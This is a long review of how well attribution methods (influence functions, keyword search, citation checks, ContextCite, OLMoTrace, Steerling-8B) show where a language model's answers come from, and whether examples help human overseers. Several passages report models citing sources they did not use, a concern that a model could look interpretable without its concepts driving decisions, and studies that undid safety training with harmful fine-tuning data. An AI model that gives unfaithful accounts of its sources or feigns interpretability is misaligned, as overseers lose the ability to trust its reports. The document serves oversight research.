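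Keyword search was a strong competitor. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, since a search for "himself" returns sentences containing "himself", and it matched the best influence method on questions. It did worse on facts, where the subtraction left little to search for except the name of the answer, but it improved substantially without the subtraction. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TrackStar, had already reported that BM25 was better at retrieving text that states a given fact.

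### What the other sentences were

For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Warsaw without Poland, and 19% mentioned both. Smaller shares stated the same relation for a different answer, or contained a phrase like "capital of" with neither entity. About 22% of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their rescaling of the gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text, so some of the single-entity matches are an artifact.

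Some of these sentences may not be mistakes. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the researchers had also removed sentences that named only one of a fact's two entities, yet they counted such sentences as misses when scoring the lists. Removing the evidence also reduced accuracy on facts that the corpus supported by surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the general text. Only 261 and 52 facts, respectively, met the condition that the full model got them right and the filtered model got them wrong. Sometimes removal even helped. Without Warsaw in the training text, the model had one fewer wrong candidate for the capital of the Czech Republic and could answer Prague.

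The grammatical results included similar near misses. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links "boy" with "his". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such sentences have an effect, using 270 small models trained for the purpose. For 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers deleted the most influential sentences that did *not* contain the pattern, and accuracy fell more than when they deleted equally many at random. So an overseer who sees "the boy hurt his knee" may be wrong to conclude that the method failed, as with the dog photographs that helped a network recognize a fish.

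Some of the odd results on a list are real influences and others come from the scoring, and an overseer can't tell which are which from the list alone. Both studies used small models, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so the exact percentages could change.

### Invented facts, and how repetition hides them

If a fact appears only in certain training documents, a model that knows it must have learned it from them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B (trained it further on a small specialized dataset) in October 2026. The dataset contained two kinds of invented knowledge: functions that always return the same value, and arbitrary sorting rules, such as one that sends stalled vehicles to a particular queue. The test questions used wording that appeared in none of the training documents.

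Yu and colleagues varied how many documents taught each fact. For a fact taught by N documents, recall is the fraction of those documents in the method's top N. For the made-up functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35. When the researchers added documents that imitated the format of the questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 stayed strong in every setting because the functions' unique names and the rules' distinctive attributes appeared in both the question and its sources.

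We should expect some decline, since each of 50 documents that state the same fact has little effect of its own. But that can't be the main explanation, because Yu and colleagues recovered most of the missing documents by combining the same gradients differently.

Influence methods can rank irrelevant documents above those that state the relevant fact, because a document's score combines contributions from all its tokens and only a few of them state the fact. Suppose a document has 200 tokens. Three contribute 1 point each, and the other 197 contribute independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The three tokens add 3 points in total, but the combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √197 ≈ 4.2, so many irrelevant documents will score higher by luck.

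The usual training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The derivatives with respect to p are −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds.

If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the token that states the fact and 0.20 to a filler word, cross-entropy multiplies their log-odds gradients by 0.01 and 0.80. This gives the filler word 80 times as much weight as the token that states the fact. Training on 50 documents about a fact makes the model confident about the tokens that taught it the fact, so repetition can hide the documents it learned the fact from.

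The repair uses log-odds gradients and averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and imitation documents, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all settings, the combination added between 35 points of recall (for TrackStar) and 72 (for gradient similarity).

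Yu and colleagues also tested the repair on an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. At the largest removal, using log-odds alone increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using both changes increased it from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Restricting the tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so most of the benefit came from changing the loss.

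The original score follows from the influence formula, which assumes the loss used in training. The log-odds version departs from that derivation, so its support comes from experiments. Its users must also choose how many tokens to keep. Ten worked well for the functions, but the sorting rules needed more. Someone investigating a real output can't tune this number the same way, because they don't already know which training examples were the source. The tests covered only one-token answers.

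Evidence from pretraining supports the same conclusion. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic text in a small model. Dropping the top 10% of documents by EK-FAC influence cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the high scores came from common function words or from stray tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers instead penalized small clusters of influential tokens, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

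### When plain similarity does better

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, which was enough to undo the models' safety training. They then checked whether the training example that each method ranked highest for a harmful answer was one of the 20. Influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama when half of the data was harmful, but when 8% was harmful, they were right at most 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. A method that compared the model's internal representations of the training example and the harmful answer was right 97.7% of the time.

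The comparison favors similarity, because Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones, and those examples resembled the queries. The same similarity method was weak throughout the test by Yu and colleagues, in which the questions were designed to look unlike their sources. The method also did worse further down its list of results. On Mistral with 8% harmful data, its first result was harmful 96% of the time, but only 16.1% of its top 20 were.

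Li and colleagues suggest several causes for the failures. The most convincing is damping, the constant λ added to make the curvature matrix invertible. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the method divides by 0.101, which is almost the same as dividing by λ alone. The curvature correction then nearly vanishes, leaving plain gradient similarity. This would explain why methods with and without the correction got nearly identical scores. The correction need not vanish with every method, though. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, then removed 300 examples and retrained. Perplexity was 23.05 after removing the examples EK-FAC ranked most influential, 22.45 after removing those ranked highest by gradient similarity, and 22.15 after removing random ones.

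Another of Li and colleagues' arguments is weaker. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama's parameters equally far, by 0.13, although only the harmful data changed its safety. They conclude that parameter changes may not reflect behavior. But the influence formula depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, and the directions differed. By their own figures, the two fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, almost exactly as far apart as two steps of 0.13 would end if they started at the same point and went at right angles.

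Different methods also return different examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Rankings based on gradients had a negligible correlation with rankings based on text embeddings. When they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type (guessing gives 50%). This disagreement means that an embedding search can't replace an influence calculation, even though it takes less compute, but it doesn't show which method is right.

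The errors of trajectory methods accumulate over a training run, so their scores are least reliable for examples used early. On a small image network trained with the largest step size, Deng and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the scores and the effects of actually removing examples. They also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining and correlates at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. Developers could report this estimate next to each score.

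### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Overseers often care about behavior broader than facts and grammar, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users or leans to one political side. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee looked for the sources of seven such behaviors in a version of the open model OLMo 3, fine-tuned on about 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples using several methods, including EK-FAC, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random, though refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from telling people that their feelings are valid.

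To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on such advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. They removed half of the mixture in different ways:

| Who or what chose the examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.72% |
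| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Similar shifts in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Linear classifier on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Each percentage in the last column comes from 800 answers, so the gap between EK-FAC and random choice could easily be chance. In the most effective approach, a language model read the documents and judged their content, without estimating influence. This works when the harmful material is recognizable. On the broader behaviors, the language model did no better than the other methods, so influence functions weren't the only method that failed there.

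Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired most of these behaviors before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant-like character that almost any fine-tuning data could bring out. That would also explain why models trained only on coding problems still presented both sides of an issue and leaned liberal. Those models did not, however, become more likely to refuse requests.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues asked whether the selected examples were poor choices or deletion was a poor way to use them. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their EK-FAC influence on whether four models decline to answer unanswerable questions, and selected 2.5% of the data. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers as either refusals or attempted replies moved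 the models strongly in the intended direction. Rewriting random examples had less effect.

Repeating the experiment with refusals of harmful requests produced a similar pattern. On one safety test, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples to comply with harmful requests lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On another set of harmful prompts, however, random examples worked almost as well (0.346, against 0.334 for the selected ones).

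This supports using influence rankings only to help developers find good places to edit when they want to change a behavior. But a rewritten example is a new example, so its effect is weak evidence of what the model learned from the original. Matlin and colleagues point out more generally that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing it are different experiments, so evidence about one doesn't carry over to another. Someone contesting a decision needs to know what effect the original data had, and the deletion results are discouraging on that question.

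### Thousands of documents that each teach a little

Deletion may fail even when the scores are accurate, because the behavior depends on too many examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* examined models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the top texts for a small model tend to share words with the output, while those for a larger model are more likely to share a theme or a way of reasoning. This makes it harder for a reader to see why they are on the list. Yet the influence of a text fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the output. A sentence that names a city and then its country might contribute almost nothing to an output that names the country first, although a person would consider it perfect evidence.

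To study reasoning, Ruis and colleagues ranked five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on how two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered questions. Each model got 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though answers to many of the individual steps occurred elsewhere in the five million documents.

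The top documents for mathematics questions instead showed how to solve that type of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when the numbers differed, which was not true of most factual questions. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned a procedure from many demonstrations and did not look up stored answers.

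They acknowledge that the decisive documents may instead lie outside their sample, which is a small part of the training data. They think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports this view. For the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total positive influence for mathematics than for facts, although they suspect this could be noise. "Diffuse" can therefore mean that each document contributes little or that the contributions are evenly spread, and one can be true without the other.

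An overseer would need to know how influence is spread across the documents, and a list of ten doesn't show it. In both studies, influence near the top of the ranking fell roughly as a power of the rank. If this held for all five million documents and influence were proportional to 1/rank, the top ten would account for about 18% of the total and the top 500 for 42%. If it were proportional to 1/√rank, those shares would be 0.1% and 1%. The top-ten list could be the same in both cases. Printing the list's share of total influence beside it would at least warn the reader when that share is small, although the share is only as accurate as the influence estimates and ignores overlap between documents.

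When the share is tiny, the individual documents matter less than what they have in common. Ruis and colleagues found that StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much programming content, supplied ten times as many of the top documents for mathematical questions as its share of the training data would predict. An overseer can then ask how well the model would do this kind of problem without StackExchange. Testing that takes a few training runs on a smaller model, whereas testing five million documents one at a time is impractical. The tests may still show that no single source was necessary, as with the political lean that appeared after training on only code.

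## Do retrieved documents show why a language model answered as it did?

Testing whether a training example shaped an answer can require retraining the model. A document in the model's input is much easier to test, because anyone who can run the model can change the document and ask the question again. Retrieval therefore looks like a good way to base a language model's answers on something an overseer can check.

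How much retrieved documents explain a model's answer depends largely on whether the software retrieves them before the model answers, as in retrieval-augmented generation, or afterwards. A document found afterwards could have influenced the answer only if the model had also trained on it, and the search alone can't show that the training mattered.

### Right citation, wrong reason

A typical retrieval-augmented system uses BM25 or embeddings to compare the question with a collection of texts, and picks about five passages. It numbers them and puts them in the prompt with an instruction to cite them. The model writes its answer token by token, and it predicts a marker such as "[2]" in the same way as any other text. Nothing in this procedure makes the model take a fact from passage 2 before it writes "[2]", so the fact may come from its training data instead.

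*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct and the system retrieved the document beforehand and the document causally affected the statement. Suppose a model states from its training alone that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a passage that happens to agree. That citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They also point out that some systems add citations in a separate step after the answer is complete, so those citations can't reflect how the model produced it.

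Whether a model relied on the document it cites can matter in practice even when every citation is correct. Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends the right dose of a drug and cites the hospital's guideline, but would have recommended the same dose without it. If the hospital later lowers the dose in the guideline, the chatbot may keep recommending the old dose while citing a guideline that now contradicts it. Checking the earlier citations would not have revealed this risk.

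### Four planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They took short statements from its answers, usually two to four tokens long, added them to other documents and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

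These rates lack a control, since the model might have cited some of the documents without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) included a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

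Planting four words in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web text. Without the planted words the rate is zero by design, because the input is identical to the original. Comparing against the original input mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but it had cited all of them before the planting.

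Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that matching words can determine which source the model cites. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article the first time, even if its citation changed the second time. A citation that doesn't change may also accompany an answer the model produced from memory. The study also tested three search agents trained from this model with rewards for correct answers. They differed from it by at most 4.3 percentage points on any dataset, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

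*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) investigates the cause inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model was asked questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one, and internal activity was copied from one run into the other. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The activity at that word apparently encoded that the name also occurs in the document.

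Activity at the answer was not among the most decisive influences on the citation. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components responsible for citing by a factor of 1.2, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the answers barely changed. So this model seems to cite partly in parallel with answering, at least for questions about single facts.

### Changing a fact in the source

A more direct test is to edit the document so that it contradicts the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one and asked again. The value in the new answer came from the passages if it is the false one, and from memory if it is the original.

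| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, share with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% |

The retrieved passages determined at least 84% of the answers that the test could classify, which is fairly encouraging for retrieval. But the larger models attached citations to answers from memory about as often as to answers from the passages, so an overseer can't identify answers from memory by looking for missing citations.

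The exact rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. So the test partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible source, and a model can read a passage carefully before rejecting it. An early version of the test also left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

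In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model output both the date in the passage and the date from its training, with a warning that the source looked wrong. This is more useful to an overseer because it makes the conflict visible.

Developers usually check citations with another model that judges whether a passage supports a sentence. This check can't reveal that an answer came from memory if the passage also supports it, as it normally does. Abbas and colleagues found that such a checker did no better than chance, and they attribute this to that limitation. However, they had edited the original date out of every passage, so in all 35 answers that the 7-billion-parameter model gave from memory, the cited passage didn't contain the stated date. A simple comparison of dates would have flagged all of them. The limitation is real, but this result mostly shows that the checker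 was bad at noticing wrong dates.

### Removing a source

Another approach is to take a source away and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for many random combinations of sentences at once. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays in the input and 0 if the software removes it, and let p(v) be the probability the model then gives to its original answer. ContextCite fits

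log(p(v)/(1 − p(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d,

and uses the weight wᵢ as the score of sentence i. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

Later methods are faster or more detailed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates the scores in less than half the time of one pass through the model, using attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score single words, such as a year or a name, by how much they would help a nearest-neighbor predictor produce the answer. They report accuracy gains of 11% to 23% over earlier methods on two tests. But the language model did not use that predictor to produce its answer, so Rudin's objection to explaining one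 model with another applies.

Removal has a more basic problem with facts that the model already learned in training. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.99 with the supporting sentence in its input. If the model didn't learn the fact in training, removing the sentence might lower the probability to 0.02, a drop of about 8.5 on ContextCite's scale. If it did, the probability might fall only to 0.95, a drop of about 1.7. The sentence gets a much lower score in the second case, even if the model processed it the same way in both.

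Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, showed this by training three models on some of the material they later supplied as context for cybersecurity questions. After training, scores from ContextCite and two other methods that work by removing passages shifted downward. The passages' rankings also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The researchers call such scores unfaithful. That seems too harsh, since a low score correctly indicates that the model would have given the same answer without the passage. The score is misleading when a reader takes it to mean that the passage was irrelevant.

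Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the training material. The best method was right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This test doesn't directly measure which source the model used for an answer, because a model can read a passage it has already trained on. Abbas and colleagues measured this more directly by using altered dates. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.507 at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. Testing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model.

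The best signal in the comparison was how much the passages as a whole changed the model's prediction at the disputed date, which averaged 0.79. But this signal mostly detects whether the model can produce the date without the passages. The 7-billion-parameter model could do so for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of those, so an alarm based on this signal would be wrong more than half the time.

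### Asking the model where its answer came from

An overseer could also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context or Knowledge* with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model answer from a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, then deleted the document from the model's working memory, or replaced it, before asking for the source. All four models still named the document in every case.

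They then paired two runs that had both answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one with an unrelated sentence. Copying the stored activity for the question and answer from one run into the other always reversed the reported source. The models' reports therefore relied on information stored while answering and were not just plausible explanations produced afterwards.

This is surprisingly encouraging, but the trace may show only that a relevant document was available. A model that answers "Paris" with a supporting document in its input names that document as its source, though it would have given the same answer without it. Afendulev and colleagues say they have not established whether such reports are accurate in general, and their main tests included only runs in which the original report was the expected one.

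### Searching the training data for the same words

OLMoTrace takes a finished answer and searches the training data for its exact words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (*OLMoTrace*, 2025) built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of the models' training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, whereas estimating influence over that much text would take years on a few processors.

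The search is fast because the developers sort the training text in advance. They take the string that runs onward from each position in the text and put all these strings in order, as in a dictionary. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the software looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match must be with one of the two neighboring entries. Even in a single list of 4.6 trillion entries, repeated halving finds the place in about 42 steps, and the software runs the lookups for all starting words in parallel.

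Most of the matches are uninteresting, so the software filters them. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each matching stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more, and uses BM25 to rank them by how well they fit the question and answer.

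A match proves that the words were in the training data. This could help a writer who suspects that a developer used her text, or a reader who wants to open the original web page and judge its reliability. But Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it.

In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem, and its calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in its training data. This match doesn't show that the model copied the step, because a model that had learned the general formula would write the same line. Ruis and colleagues found that models seem to learn such procedures from many demonstrations.

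The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because a small change in wording is enough to break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On stretches of more than 15 tokens, its ranking score was 29.7 to 45.3 points below that of a competing method, on a scale where 100 means the true source always comes first. Each renamed variable cut the text into shorter pieces that many documents shared. OLMoTrace did better than its competitor on stretches of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

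### Steerling-8B: similar passages and named concepts

A search by embedding can find paraphrases that a search for exact words misses. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, combines such a search with a layer of concepts that people can read. Its developer, Guide Labs, released it in February 2026.

The layer sits just before the output. As Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes it, the software splits the model's final embedding h into three parts:

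h = k + u + r.

Here k is a weighted sum of about 33,000 known concepts, which are labeled in the training text, and u is a weighted sum of about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual r is whatever remains. Because the output step is linear, each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. As with PRISM, though, the breakdown is informative only if the residual contributes little.

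Guide Labs' launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 84% includes concepts the model learned without labels, so the concepts labeled from the start must contribute a smaller share.

For training data, the software searches an index of about 11 billion passages for those whose embeddings are closest to the output's. The index takes up 808 GB, with each embedding compressed from 4,096 bytes to 64. In a test that used 1,000 passages from the index as queries, the search returned the passage itself among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression does little damage to the search, but the test didn't measure whether the passages it returns had any effect on an output.

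Guide Labs writes, "We do not claim training influence", under the heading "Similarity not causation". It requires only that the passages be close to the output in the model's own representation, which it says is the case when the search uses the same encoder that feeds the prediction. But the embeddings in the index come from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a separate network that the company used to label the training text. If the software embeds outputs with that network too, the results reflect similarity in that network's representation, not necessarily in Steerling's.

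The launch announcement makes much stronger claims. It says Steerling can "trace any token it generates" to its training data, and it lists the training data that "drove the output" among the things the model can trace. The accompanying demonstration shows how often the concepts in a piece of output occur in sources such as Wikipedia and ArXiv, and presents these frequencies as evidence of where the model's knowledge comes from. But they don't show which source the model learned from. A customer who read only the announcement would expect evidence that the company's own paper disclaims.

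Steerling's concept layer seems to reduce performance only modestly. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with the effect of less training. The company's smaller experiments with and without the layer are more relevant. In those, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The company also had to label the training text with concepts, which ordinary developers don't need to do.

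A forum post that takes its title from the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objects instead that training rewards the model for activating concepts that match human labels, so it might learn to look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The linear output step partly addresses this, because changing a concept's activation necessarily changes the token scores. But it doesn't ensure that a concept contains only what its label suggests. Guide Labs acknowledges this and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender, in which case an overseer would see "sports" and miss that the decision depended on gender.

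The company had eight raters compare names for 34 concepts with lists of words typical of each. On average, they gave the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence that the labels fit the words, but the gender example would pass the same test, since a list of typical sports words could look normal.

### One answer, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a chatbot states that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and an auditor wants to know what the date is based on.

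The chatbot cites a tourism page from its input that gives the same date. The auditor can conclude that the page supports the answer, which is all that many readers need. To find out whether the chatbot relies on the page, she changes 1962 to 1965 in the page, its title and every other retrieved passage, and asks again. If the answer becomes 1965, the retrieved text can override what the model learned in training, and correcting a mistake in that text would probably correct the answer. If the answer stays at 1962, it comes from training despite the citation. Deleting the pages would be less informative, because a model that learned the date in training would answer 1962 whether or not it had been relying on them.

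OLMoTrace finds the same phrase in a training document. She can conclude that the model had an opportunity to learn the date there, and if the date were wrong, she could reasonably suspect the document. But she can't conclude that the document was the source, because the training data probably contain many other statements of the date in different words, which the search can't find. A model retrained without this document would very likely give the same answer.

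An embedding search returns a passage about the Eiffel Tower and the 1889 World's Fair. The passage doesn't support the date, and the auditor can conclude only that some encoder places the two texts close together. If most of the closest passages come from one travel site, the search could still help her choose a source to test by retraining.

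## Do people oversee AI better when they are shown examples?

Even an example that determined a decision is useful to an overseer only if it helps her judge more accurately whether the decision is right. Researchers can test this by showing people a mix of correct and incorrect predictions, with and without examples, and counting how many correct ones they accept and how many incorrect ones they reject.

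Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation doesn't show whether it helps them judge a model's predictions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on 950 people. On average, participants would give up explanations only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on how risky the task was. Yet the explanations had often failed to help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. After they learned their scores, their average rating of how well they understood the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

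Both rates matter. If the software is right in a share p of cases, and people accept a share a of its right predictions and reject a share r of its wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is

pa + (1 − p)r.

A person who accepts every prediction scores p, so with software that is right 90% of the time, that person gets 90% of decisions right without any oversight. Most of the experiments below therefore use predictions that are wrong about half the time, so that blind acceptance scores only about 50%. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but it also rewards suspicion more than everyday use would.

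The result for person and software together should also be compared with the result for each alone. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. The clinicians were off by an average of 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days when they saw a model's predictions. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it.

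### Examples that people can judge for themselves

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared examples with heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the classifier. They recruited 320 people online, showed them photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, each of a different type, and a fifth saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Each person judged 30 photographs, some of which the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier.

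On photographs of everyday objects and animals, people shown nearest neighbors were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people given no explanation and between 72.1% and 73.9% for the groups shown heatmaps. On dog breeds, people shown neighbors did worse than those given no explanation, scoring 57.2% compared with 61.7%.

This is probably because viewers have to compare the photograph with its neighbors themselves. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph clearly lacked. But few people can tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog, so pictures of the wrong breed seemed to confirm the classifier's answer.

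The damage on dogs came from the altered photographs. On unaltered ones, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbors scored 82.9%. A simple rule that accepts any prediction above a set confidence scored 81.1%, and every other group of people scored below that. On unaltered everyday photographs, the rule scored 80.8%, people with no explanation scored 84.8%, and people shown neighbors scored about four points higher than those with no explanation. So people improved on the rule most where they already knew the subject.

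None of this required the examples to be faithful, because an aid can help people check an answer without showing anything about how the model reached it. The classifier was an ordinary network, and the software looked up the neighbors after the classifier had decided. One of the heatmaps came from a program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture and has no access to the classifier, yet people did about as well with it (72.1%) as with a standard heatmap computed from the classifier (72.6%).

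In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025), 98 participants with no expertise in Kannada, an Indian script, judged a network's readings of handwritten Kannada digits. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. Participants saw three training examples of the predicted digit with each reading. One group saw the nearest neighbors, and the other saw examples chosen to be typical of the digit. To choose the typical examples, the software builds a reference image from the median value of each pixel across all training images of the digit. It then picks the examples closest to this image in the regions that matter most for recognizing the digit.

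People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the readings correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 65% and 21% for those who saw nearest neighbors. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per image rather than 15.7. They were more doubtful about wrong readings but not about right ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they rated the examples, so a survey would not have detected the improvement.

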